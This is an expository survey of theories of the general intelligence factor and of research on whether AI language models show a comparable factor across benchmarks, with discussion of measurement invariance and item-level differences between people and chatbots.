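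Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, defends Spearman by arguing that Thomson assumed general ability and then cut it into pieces. In Thomson's model, any element can help with any test, and how many elements a test uses depends on the test, not on luck. This is a fair objection to Thomson's claim that chance alone explains the pattern. It also shows that "no general ability" can be misleading, because people with more elements would tend to do better on everything. But the elements are separate things, so knowing how many a person has would not reveal which ones, and a single process need not be responsible for them all.

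### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and colleagues propose that abilities become correlated as they develop. They borrow their mathematics from ecology, where the species in a lake may all thrive together because they support one another, even though no single "lake quality" makes them thrive. Their equation for the growth of ability i is:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

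The first part describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at Kᵢ, a limit set by the person's biological resources for that ability. The parameter aᵢ sets how fast this happens. The second part adds the growth in ability i that comes from every other ability j, and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of that effect. For example, a better short-term memory may help a child learn better strategies, which in turn make her memory more efficient.

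When growth stops, the left side of the equation is zero, and the rest simplifies to xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. If two abilities help each other with a strength of .3, a person whose limits are both 10 will reach 14.3 in each. Another person, whose limits are 14 for the first ability and 10 for the second, will reach 18.7 and 15.6. She ends up ahead in both, although only her first limit is higher. If the two limits are uncorrelated across people and vary equally, the abilities will correlate .6 / 1.09 = .55.

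Such a model can therefore produce a positive manifold from unrelated limits. It may also explain why tests in early childhood predict later intelligence poorly, since the abilities have not yet had time to influence one another. However, this does not show that mutual help actually produces the correlations. People's limits may also be correlated, in which case common causes and mutual help could both contribute.

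### Overlapping processes

Process overlap theory updates Thomson's idea and makes its psychology more specific. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) presents the theory as an account of the general factor that does not equate the factor with general intelligence. In the version summarised in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021), each test draws on several general processes for controlling attention and several processes specific to its subject. A number puzzle and a spatial puzzle might both require the test-taker to keep a rule in mind and ignore a tempting wrong answer, but only the number puzzle requires arithmetic.

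The general processes produce positive correlations across the whole battery. Burgoyne et al. (2022) explain that tests of the same ability also share subject-specific processes, so they correlate more closely with each other. The theory therefore predicts both a general factor and the broad abilities below it. Some defenders of g do not regard the theory as a rival. One reply is titled *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016). Part of the disagreement is about the word "general", which in one ordinary sense describes attention processes that nearly every test requires. But if there are several such processes, two people with the same g score may have different strengths.

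### The evidence for a common cause

Defenders of a single cause argue that the sampling model makes wrong predictions. Van der Maas and colleagues list three objections from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck:

- Complex tests should have the highest loadings on g because they use the most elements, but some very narrow tests have high loadings too. Spearman's own estimate for pitch discrimination was .94.
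- Tests that look alike should share more elements than tests that do not. Yet searching a display for an item and searching one's memory for an item correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly.
- Brain damage should weaken many abilities at once if every test uses elements from all over the mind, but it sometimes impairs only one.

Eysenck (1987) also cited studies of reaction times and of the brain's electrical responses. According to Tredoux, Eysenck considered the sampling theory unlikely given data from very simple tasks. If such tasks need few elements, it is hard to see why performance on them should be related to performance on complex tests. A general property of the brain, such as its speed or efficiency, would explain the relationship more naturally.

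These objections are strongest against the simplest version of the sampling model. Thomson had already suggested that similar tests might draw on a limited pool of elements rather than the whole mind. Process overlap theory is also consistent with specific effects of brain damage, because losing a process for language should mainly affect verbal tests. The results for simple tasks are a bigger problem, though attention might affect those tasks too.

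Researchers have variously proposed processing speed, working memory, brain size and neural efficiency as the single cause of g. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that there is ample evidence that such factors play a major role in intelligence, but report that none has won general acceptance as that cause. They also note that Jensen himself sometimes argued that g might not correspond to a single process.

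### A measure of a cause and an index

The dispute affects what a total score means. A score is reflective if one underlying attribute causes the results on all the components, much as a fever raises the readings of several thermometers. It is formative, or a composite index, if the components define it. A consumer price index, for example, combines the prices of rent, food and other goods using chosen weights. In a simpler index with equal weights for rent and food only, a 10% rise in rent alone raises the index by 5%. That result is correct even though the two prices did not move together.

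Kovacs and Conway (2019) regard IQ as an index of specific abilities, not a reflection of one general ability. Thomson made the same comparison in a 1950 passage that Tredoux quotes, suggesting that factors might be no more real than an average or a cost-of-living index. He added that Spearman's g might still become real by being useful and influential in people's lives. The next edition of his book left the passage out.

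A reflective score supports more conclusions than an index does. Testers can swap one good test for another without changing what the total measures, and they can say that a person solved a problem partly because of a high level of the attribute. If one result is far below the others, they have reason to suspect an error or something peculiar to that test. Swapping a component of an index changes what the total means, and the total cannot explain the components. A 5% rise in the price index does not cause rents to go up or show that bus fares rose by 5%.

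An index can still be fair and useful if its weights suit its purpose. Someone hiring an office assistant might give half the weight to writing and half to bookkeeping, whether or not the two abilities correlate. An average of 90 made up of 100 in three subjects and 60 in a fourth is doubtful evidence of one broad ability, but it is acceptable as an index if the user cares equally about all four subjects.

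An index can also predict results on tests it does not include, as long as the correlations are known. In the four-test example, the total would correlate .6 × √.75 = .52 with a fifth test that had a loading of .6. An employer who tests applicants from the same population can use that figure whether Spearman or Thomson was right. The cause of the correlations matters when circumstances change, for example if applicants start to practise one of the tests. If the tests share a common cause, raising vocabulary scores through practice alone should not change arithmetic scores. If abilities help each other grow, real gains in vocabulary might eventually improve arithmetic too.

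### Differences between people and the mind of one person

Factor analysis describes how people differ, so it can miss what they have in common. If everyone in a study reads equally well, reading will not appear as a factor, even if nobody could take the tests without it. A clear general factor can also appear when nothing in any person's mind corresponds to it, as in the models of Thomson and of van der Maas and colleagues.

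A pattern across people can even reverse within each person. Skilled typists tend to be both faster and more accurate than beginners, so speed and accuracy correlate positively across a group. But when a typist types faster than usual, she will probably make more mistakes. A researcher with only the group's results might wrongly advise everyone to speed up. Researchers need to test one person many times to find out how that person's abilities vary together, and they need experiments on the processes involved to find out how the abilities work. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, observe that psychologists still largely study general mechanisms and individual differences separately, and argue that joining the two fields requires models of the mechanisms.

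A correlation of .48 between vocabulary and arithmetic therefore means that, in the population studied, people with better arithmetic tend to have better vocabulary. It does not mean that a graduate who improves her arithmetic will also improve her vocabulary. The correlation may be different among people who all studied the same subject, or among people admitted to a university for their high scores. There is even less reason to expect the same correlation among language models, so researchers who look for a general factor in models' scores have to estimate the correlations for models separately.

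## Whether AI models show a general factor

To look for anything like a general factor in AI models, researchers treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. They have repeatedly found that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, often more consistently than people do across human tests. The cause is much less clear, because newer, larger and better-funded models also tend to do better on almost everything.

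### How closely benchmarks agree

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used methods from research on human intelligence to study AI models. In March 2024, they downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many of the models were near-copies of one another, and removing those, partly by comparing names and sizes, left 591.

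One study gave AI models 12 tests, three for each of four abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and subject knowledge. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, and they averaged .73, compared with about .45 to .50 for human ability tests. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in the models' scores, compared with a typical 40% to 50% for people. Omega hierarchical, the share of variance in the total score that reflects the general factor, was .94, while human batteries usually reach the middle or high .80s.

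The four abilities did not correspond to four factors. One of the tests of fluid reasoning was Hellaswag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene. It correlated only .45 and .58 with the other two reasoning tests, which were mathematical, but .95 with a reading test in which the model picks the right word to complete a sentence. By Campbell and Fiske's criteria, this is poor evidence that the three reasoning tests measure the same ability. The similar format of the two completion tests may explain their high correlation.

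Ilić and Gignac's planned statistical model produced impossible results, including negative variances. After trying alternatives, they settled on a general factor plus a smaller one for reading and subject knowledge. They also allowed three pairs of tests to correlate for reasons outside these factors, adding one of the pairs because the software indicated that it would improve the fit. The 65.6% and the .94 come from this revised model and need confirming on new data, but the positive correlations do not depend on the model.

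Part of the contrast with people comes from the tests. Chance errors lower correlations, but they have less effect on longer tests, and many of these tests had hundreds of questions, more than a person could answer without tiring. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was .63. The battery was also narrow, with no tests of spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Even so, the verbal tests in the Wechsler intelligence scales, which are also fairly similar, correlate only about .55 to .60 in people.

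Other researchers have used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied it to 77 models from 21 families. A family is one developer's models of different sizes, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The first component, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, captured nearly 80% of the variance. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. Together, the three components captured about 97%.

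Such percentages depend on the number of tests. If k tests all correlate r with one another, then:

first component's share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If every pair of tests correlates at .5, the first principal component explains 55% of the variance when there are ten tests, 60% when there are five and 75% when there are two. A high percentage from a few benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence of a general factor than the same percentage from many.

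Researchers have not agreed on how many factors underlie AI models' benchmark scores. Ryan Kearns's master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes a 2023 analysis of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues, who found three factors: language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Kearns notes that the factor model fitted poorly, as Burnell and colleagues had expected with so small a sample.

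If models had separate abilities, benchmarks on the same subject should also agree more closely than benchmarks on different subjects. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median rank correlation of .79 within a category and .68 between categories. (One passage of its write-up reverses the two figures, apparently by mistake.) So the subject makes some difference, but a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another nearly as well when the two are in different categories.

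### The effect of release dates

Pooling old and new models can by itself create a general factor. Suppose half the models in a study date from 2022 and average 30 in both coding and history, while the other half date from 2025 and average 70 in both. Within each year, the two scores are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 10. Each test has a variance of 20² + 10² = 500, of which 400 comes from the gap between the years. That gap also gives the two tests a covariance of 400, so across the whole sample they correlate 400 / 500 = .80. Pooling children aged five to fifteen would have the same effect, since older children do better on most tests.

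In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tried to remove this effect. He collected published scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks, although 58% of the possible scores were missing. Nineteen models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variance.

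He then fitted a straight-line trend to each benchmark and subtracted it, leaving how far each model scored above or below what its release date predicted. The trend accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. After he removed it, the first component still captured 77% of the remaining variance, and all ten correlations were positive, with an average of .71. Release dates therefore seem to explain some of the general factor but not most of it, at least for these 19 models.

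Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have specialised. He divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks, leaving out graduate-level science.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | .72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | .90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | .73 | 80% |
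| September 2024 onwards | 4 | .43 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, but the 64% comes from only four models. For a single correlation of .43 among four independent test-takers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.91 to .98. Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models in the third period, which destroys any real relationship between benchmarks, and the first component still captured 64% or more in 5% of the shuffles. With four models, chance would produce such a figure more often, though Krakauer acknowledges that he could not run this check on the last period. Some of the benchmarks were also close to saturation by then, which would lower the correlations even if one ability lay behind all the scores.

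The comparison between the second and third periods is slightly better, because each period has seven models with scores on all five core benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer attributes this drop to real differences in how developers built their models. He may be right, but with so few models, a few unusual ones could also explain it. He also found no statistically reliable second component in any period he could check.

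Individual correlations are uncertain too. Krakauer's text gives a range of .42 to .96 for eight benchmarks, while the caption to his correlation chart reports .04 between a programming benchmark and a hard knowledge test that is not among the eight. Some of these correlations may be based on as few as five models. The correlations support a general tendency for scores to rise together, but can't show precisely which benchmarks belong in the same group.

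Krakauer subtracted the first component as well and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative. He takes this as a sign that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. However, the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, so what is left of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above average on one must be below average on others. If the five remainders had equal variance, their average correlation would be −.25, close to the −.24 that Krakauer found.

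### Model size

Size may explain the general factor better than release date does. Within a family, Ruan and colleagues found that the first component rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training (R² above .9). They write the relationship as:

S ≈ θ log(C) + ν

Here S is a model's capability, C is its training compute, and θ and ν are constants for its family. Within a family, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to S, but that amount differs between families. A second equation relates S to performance on a new task through a sigmoid curve. Two models with the same S should therefore do equally well on the new task, even if one used ten times as much training compute.

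This method, which Ruan and colleagues call an observational scaling law, is useful for prediction. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, carrying out tasks in several steps. They did not need GPT-4's training compute, which OpenAI has not published, because they could estimate its capability from ordinary benchmarks.

Kearns objects that researchers who use either this method or ordinary factor analysis mistake a model's size for its ability. He analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of language and reasoning puzzles. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. The number of parameters in a model, which are the values adjusted during training, accounted for 47% of the variance in that factor. Ilić and Gignac had found a weaker relationship in their sample,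 where the number of parameters had a correlation of .54 with the general factor and so accounted for about 29% of its variance.

His alternative, the structured capabilities model, separates three influences on a score. An AI model's size affects its abilities, those abilities affect its scores on groups of tasks, and an error term covers anything specific to one task. Suppose two AI models each have 7 billion parameters, so their size predicts the same abilities. If one does better on all the logic puzzles, the difference counts as ability. If it does better on only one puzzle, perhaps because the format suits it, most of the difference counts as error. Principal component analysis has no error term, so a quirk of one task can affect its estimate of capability.

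In this analysis, which included model size, the dominant factor was replaced by three factors that accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. Kearns concludes that the general factor was largely a stand-in for size. But his thesis also replaces the assumed straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. When he made that change without including size, he got almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. The split therefore seems to come mostly from the curve. All three new factors also rise with size, so they still have some influence in common.

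Treating size as a rival explanation has a deeper problem, because size may help produce the ability itself. Children's vocabulary grows with age, for example, but it is not just a stand-in for age. If larger models develop better general methods for solving problems, a general factor will track size for that reason, and removing the effect of size would remove part of what the researcher wanted to measure.

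Kearns also tested how well each method predicts unfamiliar tasks. He held out one of the 19 tasks and estimated every model's capabilities from the other 18. He used the weakest 80% of models on the held-out task to learn how it related to those capabilities, then predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. He repeated this for each task. The average squared error was 1.16 for his method, 1.47 for that of Ruan and colleagues, and 3.56 for predictions from model size alone.

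His method did better than its closest rival on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .64), and about 70% of the average advantage came from a single task. The advantage over size alone was clearer, since both methods that used scores on other tasks did better on all 19. Benchmark scores therefore contain information about a model's other abilities that its size does not provide. However, every task was multiple-choice and came from the same benchmark, so the test covers only fairly similar tasks.

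### One scale for models that took different tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes a single dimension of capability. Its formula, given earlier, relates a model's expected score on a benchmark to the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method as stitching benchmarks together.

Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the first, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on the first, which puts it 20 points above A, and 50% on the second, so the second benchmark is 20 points harder than the first. Model C took only the second benchmark and scores 88%, which puts it 20 points above B and 40 above A. The index can now compare A with C although they have no benchmark in common, and can predict that A would score about 12% on the second.

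The chain depends on Model B. If its developer had trained it heavily for the first benchmark, the method would put B too far above A, make the second benchmark look too hard, and place C too high. In practice the calculation fits thousands of such comparisons at once, so one unusual model has less effect. Epoch AI also requires at least four benchmark results for each model, runs some tests itself, and collects results from independent leaderboards, because developers may publish only flattering scores. It recalculates the whole scale when new results arrive, so a model's value can change slightly even if nobody has retested it.

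A single scale hides some differences. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with an index of 160, but has an overall index of 155 because it is weaker elsewhere. It also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data behind the index to see how much a single dimension leaves out. The first component captured about half the variance, much less than in Krakauer's five benchmarks or those of Ruan and colleagues. This analysis covered a wider range of benchmarks, all created since 2023, including tests of video understanding and computer use. The data also had many gaps, which Epoch AI filled with estimates based on the five most similar sets of results. Such estimates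 can make the data look more orderly than complete results would.

The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating a computer or running a simulated factory, but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI suggests that this reflects Anthropic's decision to focus on coding and other agentic work.

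Epoch AI uses the result to distinguish two explanations of the general dimension. In what it calls the "deep" case, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, which they do because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

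The second component slightly supports the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's work on agents did not make its models equally strong in advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence and suggests a better test: finding an unusual task that no developer has prepared for and checking whether scores on it follow the general dimension. Such a task is hard to identify because outsiders do not know what developers have included in the training data.

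### Why models are an awkward population

Since there is no census of AI models to sample from, researchers have to decide which models count as separate test-takers. Ilić and Gignac removed 85% of their original models to reduce duplication, and got similar results with larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models. This is reassuring, but models with different names can still be modified versions of the same original. Including these versions makes correlations look more certain than they are, though it does not necessarily raise them.

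Krakauer points out that overlapping training data can raise correlations between scores. This can happen without any shared process of reasoning. Suppose that, in the web text every developer uses, one page in a hundred is about law and one in a hundred is about medicine. A developer who doubles the amount of text doubles the pages on both subjects, so scores in law and medicine will tend to rise together even if the model learns the two sets of facts separately. This example fits well with Thomson's account of intelligence, in which tests draw on many small independent elements.

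Developers also know which benchmarks people will use to judge their models, and can work to improve those scores. If the richest companies buy training material for coding, mathematics and office work, their models may lead in all three, and a general factor would then partly measure spending. Human test-takers may also have had expensive schooling, but they were not designed to do well on particular tests.

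Selection can instead make the general factor look weaker. Kearns notes that companies may release only models that did well in internal tests. If a company releases a model only when its coding and mathematics scores add up to at least 150, any released model that is weak at coding must be strong at mathematics. This lowers the correlation between the two scores among released models, so the general factor among all the models that companies train could be stronger than the published results suggest.

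The population of models also changes quickly. The models in Ilić and Gignac's sample came from early 2024 and had a median size of about 7 billion parameters, and Krakauer's sample ended in December 2025. Their percentages describe those models on those benchmarks, and researchers can't assume they hold for later systems.

### What a common factor can support

The evidence justifies ranking models by a combined score when the differences are large and the benchmarks are reasonably varied. The model with the higher general score is usually the better choice for a new set of written reasoning problems. The results of Ruan and colleagues and of Kearns also support using such scores to predict performance on similar tests. For an unusual task or a specialised model, a trial on the task itself would be more informative.

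Differences between models' scores are harder to interpret than their order. Epoch AI says that a 10-point rise on its Epoch Capabilities Index should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but the steps are equal only because the formula makes them so. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units in the way that degrees Celsius do. If he is right, the index can rank models, but a 20-point gap need not be twice as large an improvement as a 10-point gap.

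A strong factor among models also doesn't establish what kind of ability they have. Ilić and Gignac doubted that theirs reflected intelligence. They call it "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it is closer to achievement, meaning skill and knowledge acquired through training. They cite the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who made a similar point after IBM's Watson, a computer designed for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, defeated two of the show's champions in 2011. Detterman proposed testing computers with a new battery written by experts on intelligence, without letting the builders add data or methods for it afterwards. Correlations among well-known benchmarks can't replace such a test, because models might have acquired all the relevant skills through targeted training.

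Finding a general factor in both models and people does not show that it is the same factor. Ilić and Gignac mention studies that found general factors in orangutans, dogs and deer. A dog with a high score on the canine factor is good at canine tests compared with other dogs, but it would make no sense to convert that score into a human IQ. A model's factor score likewise compares it with other models, so it would not reflect a weakness that all the models shared equally, such as failing to notice their own mistakes, even if that weakness mattered a great deal in a comparison with graduates.

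## Whether the same score means the same for a person and a model

Suppose a graduate and a language model each answer 70 out of 100 chemistry questions correctly. Their equal scores indicate equal ability in chemistry only if the questions measure that ability in the same way for both. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental attributes, call this condition measurement invariance. They usually check for it when comparing groups of people, such as native and non-native speakers of English.

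### The condition and its grades

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a definition that Meredith published in 1993. In simplified notation, it is:

F(x | ability, group) = F(x | ability)

If a score means the same for a person and a model, then once we know a test-taker's ability, knowing which group they belong to should not improve our prediction of their score. For example, if 30% of graduates at a certain level of ability score 65 or less, so should 30% of models at that level. The groups can still differ in average ability. An item that is easier or harder for one group at equal ability shows differential item functioning.

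Researchers often test weaker grades of invariance first. They can use the one-factor model described earlier, applied to single items and with an intercept added:

score = intercept + loading × ability + error

The intercept is the expected score at an ability of zero, and the loading, no longer standardised, is the number of points each extra unit of ability adds.

| Grade | What is the same in both groups | What researchers can compare |
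|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items go with which ability | Whether the test divides into the same abilities |
| Metric | Also the loadings | The size of differences within each group |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average ability in the two groups |

Suppose scores on a chemistry test average 50 + 10 × ability for people and 60 + 10 × ability for models. The loadings are both 10, so a gap of 10 points is one unit of ability in either group. But the intercepts are 50 and 60, so a person who scores 70 has an ability of 2, while a model that scores 70 has an ability of 1. Concluding that a system's 90 shows more ability than graduates' 70 therefore requires equal intercepts as well as equal loadings. Meredith's definition also requires chance to affect scores equally in both groups.

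### How exposure can look like ability

The one-parameter logistic model shows how much a failure of invariance can matter. It is the formula behind Epoch AI's index with the slope fixed at 1, applied to single questions:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

Suppose every question on a test has a difficulty of 0 for people, so a person with an ability of 1 has a .73 chance of answering each one correctly. A model has the same ability, but half of the questions are 1.5 units easier for it because its training data included similar ones. It has a .92 chance on those questions and a .73 chance on the rest, so it scores .828 on average. An evaluator who assumed that the questions were equally hard for both would estimate the model's ability as ln(.828 / .172), or about 1.57. If graduates' abilities are normally distributed around 1 with a standard deviation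 of 1, the model is at their median but appears to be ahead of about 72% of them.

Advantages and disadvantages do not necessarily cancel out. If the other half of the questions were 1.5 units harder for the model, perhaps because they relied on diagrams, its chance of answering each one correctly would be .38. It would then score .65 overall and seem to have an ability of only .62.

An equal advantage on every question can't be detected from the answers alone, because the formula depends only on ability minus difficulty. If all the questions were 1.5 units easier for the model, it would score .92 on each, like a person with an ability of 2.5. Tests for differential item functioning look for questions that are unusually easy or hard for a group compared with the other questions, so they can't show whether the whole test favours that group.

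### Question-by-question comparisons

Similar average scores can hide different patterns of answers. *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics* (2023) reports that ChatGPT's average on a test about graphs of motion was close to that of high-school students, but its performance on individual questions differed from theirs.

A 2026 study by Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, tested such differences formally. It used a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high-school students had taken, and the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam, which more than 4,800 people had taken. An older and a newer chatbot from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic took each test 20 times, which produced 120 sets of answers per test.

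For each question, the researchers predicted whether a test-taker would answer correctly from the test-taker's score on all the other questions. They flagged the question if also knowing whether the test-taker was a person or a chatbot improved the prediction by a statistically significant and reasonably large amount. They flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 entrance-exam questions. Compared with people who had the same score on the rest of the test, chatbots did better on four of the flagged chemistry questions and worse on six. On the flagged entrance-exam questions, they did better on six and worse on four.

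Students and chatbots had similar averages across the 22 chemistry questions (71% and 76%), but their results on some of the flagged questions were far apart.

| Chemistry question | What it involved | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Applying conservation of matter to a whole experiment | 48% | 98% |
| 16 | Tracking a solution's concentration over several steps | 43% | 92% |
| 19 | Assigning oxidation states | 37% | 80% |
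| 6 | Interpreting diagrams of solutions | 92% | 48% |
| 15 | Inferring from the wording that gas volumes are proportional to moles | 78% | 37% |

A teacher who knew only that a student had scored 76% could reasonably assume that the student could read diagrams like those in question 6, but the same assumption about a chatbot with the same score would be wrong about half the time.

The number of flagged questions depends on the method. A simpler, more common method flagged 17 chemistry questions and 29 entrance-exam questions. To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random samples of students and repeated the analysis 50 times. The simpler method still flagged many questions, while their preferred method flagged none on the entrance exam and only a few in chemistry. Those few included question 5, one of the original ten, so the evidence about it is weak.

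The 120 sets of answers came from only six chatbots, and 20 attempts by one chatbot are much more alike than the answers of 20 students. The results are therefore good evidence about these six chatbots but much weaker evidence about chatbots in general. Zeinfeld and colleagues also acknowledge that the newer chatbots may have seen some of the material in training. Two chemistry experts gave plausible explanations for why the flagged questions favoured one group, but these remain untested because the experts already knew which group each question favoured and did not examine unflagged questions for comparison.

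In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) studied differential item functioning on a larger scale, but they compared languages rather than people and models. They gave about 100 language models the same questions in translation. To put each language on the same scale as English, they used fixed points, or anchors: the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. Then they tested whether each remaining question was easier or harder in translation than the anchors implied.

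On MGSM, a set of arithmetic problems, an average of 48.3% of the tested questions differed significantly from their English versions. The average was 31.8% on a multilingual version of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, though the share reached 69% in Swahili. Difficulty shifted by an average of 1.14 units on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU. The MMLU shift is as large as the advantage in the worked example above.

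The study tested no people, so we cannot use these percentages to estimate how many questions work differently for models and graduates. They do show that a question's difficulty for a model can depend heavily on something other than its subject matter. Translation can also change how hard questions are for people. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and translation may affect larger ones less.

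### Whether people and models find the same questions hard

One reply is that a score can still mean much the same for people and models if they tend to find the same questions hard. Several studies have found that they do, but usually not strongly.

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared the probability that models assigned to the correct option with the share of people who chose it. The highest correlations, on one set of reading questions, ranged from .32 to .56 across models. On American school tests, the models agreed poorly with a statistical model of pupils' answers, although that statistical model matched pupils' actual results almost perfectly. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports similar comparisons on licensing exams for American doctors and physician assistants, where the best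 correlations were only about .33 and .39. For competition mathematics, *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of .34 between people's difficulty ratings and difficulty estimated from 35 models' answers.

A correlation of .35 means the two sets of difficulties share about 12% of their variance. The underlying agreement may be closer, because measurement error lowers the correlation, as does a test whose items are almost all easy for a model. Many of the models were also fairly small. Still, these results are far from the near-equality that invariance requires.

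Other studies report much higher agreement, but they give models a different task. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models play classrooms of students of varying ability, then used the simulated answers to estimate how hard each mathematics question was. The estimates correlated with real results for American pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12 at up to .75, .76 and .82 respectively. Models that were weaker at mathematics made better predictions than stronger ones. This suggests that models contain useful information about what pupils find hard, but it doesn't show that the same questions are hard for models when they answer for themselves. The better predictions from weaker models suggest that what is hard for models and what is hard for pupils may diverge as models improve.

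Models can also rank questions fairly well but misjudge how hard they are. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, asked ten models to judge 1,031 questions from a Brazilian national exam. The best models ranked the questions in moderate agreement with the official difficulties but systematically underestimated how hard they were. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a case in which the typical error in estimated difficulty was 1.90, on questions whose difficulty ran from −2 to 2. If the difficulties were spread evenly over that range, guessing 0 for every question would have given a typical error of about 1.2.

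Even a perfect correlation between question difficulties for people and for a model would not establish invariance. If three questions have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 for people and −2.5, −1.5 and −0.5 for a model, the correlation is 1, although every question is 1.5 units easier for the model. A high correlation would rule out many differences between individual questions, but not a general advantage across all of them.

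### What a correct answer implies

A few questions can be enough to test whether a person understands a concept, because people tend to misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a test may not work for models if they misunderstand concepts in other ways.

A haiku is a poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Suppose people either know this, believe the pattern is 5, 8 and 5, or think any three-line poem counts. A teacher can distinguish these beliefs with two poems, one 5-7-5 and one 5-8-5, because only someone with the correct belief will accept the first and reject the second. But a model might accept 5-7-5 poems only if they are about nature. If the teacher's first poem is about a frog, the model will pass the test but wrongly reject a 5-7-5 poem about a train.

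Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant example valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people may hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S with the following property:

if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

The two poems are a keystone for the three human beliefs. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers every question in a keystone correctly but its interpretation differs from f\* elsewhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real villages. If models could hold only interpretations that people hold, keystones would work for them too.

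To find out how common the problem is, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After each correct definition, the researchers asked the model to classify examples of the concept, produce its own and edit incomplete ones. The models failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. The reported failure rate for classification was .55, on a scale where random guessing scores 1, so about 27% of the answers were wrong. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme that fitted it, and then recognised that its words did not rhyme.

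These failures are evidence that a model's correct definition of a concept implies less about the model than people might expect. However, the study had no human control group for the tasks that required using a concept. Students can also recite a definition and then misapply it, which is one reason exams include problems. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understood the concepts would not make the errors the models made. They also tried requiring correct classifications as well as a definition before crediting a model with understanding, but this raised the success rate on further examples only modestly.

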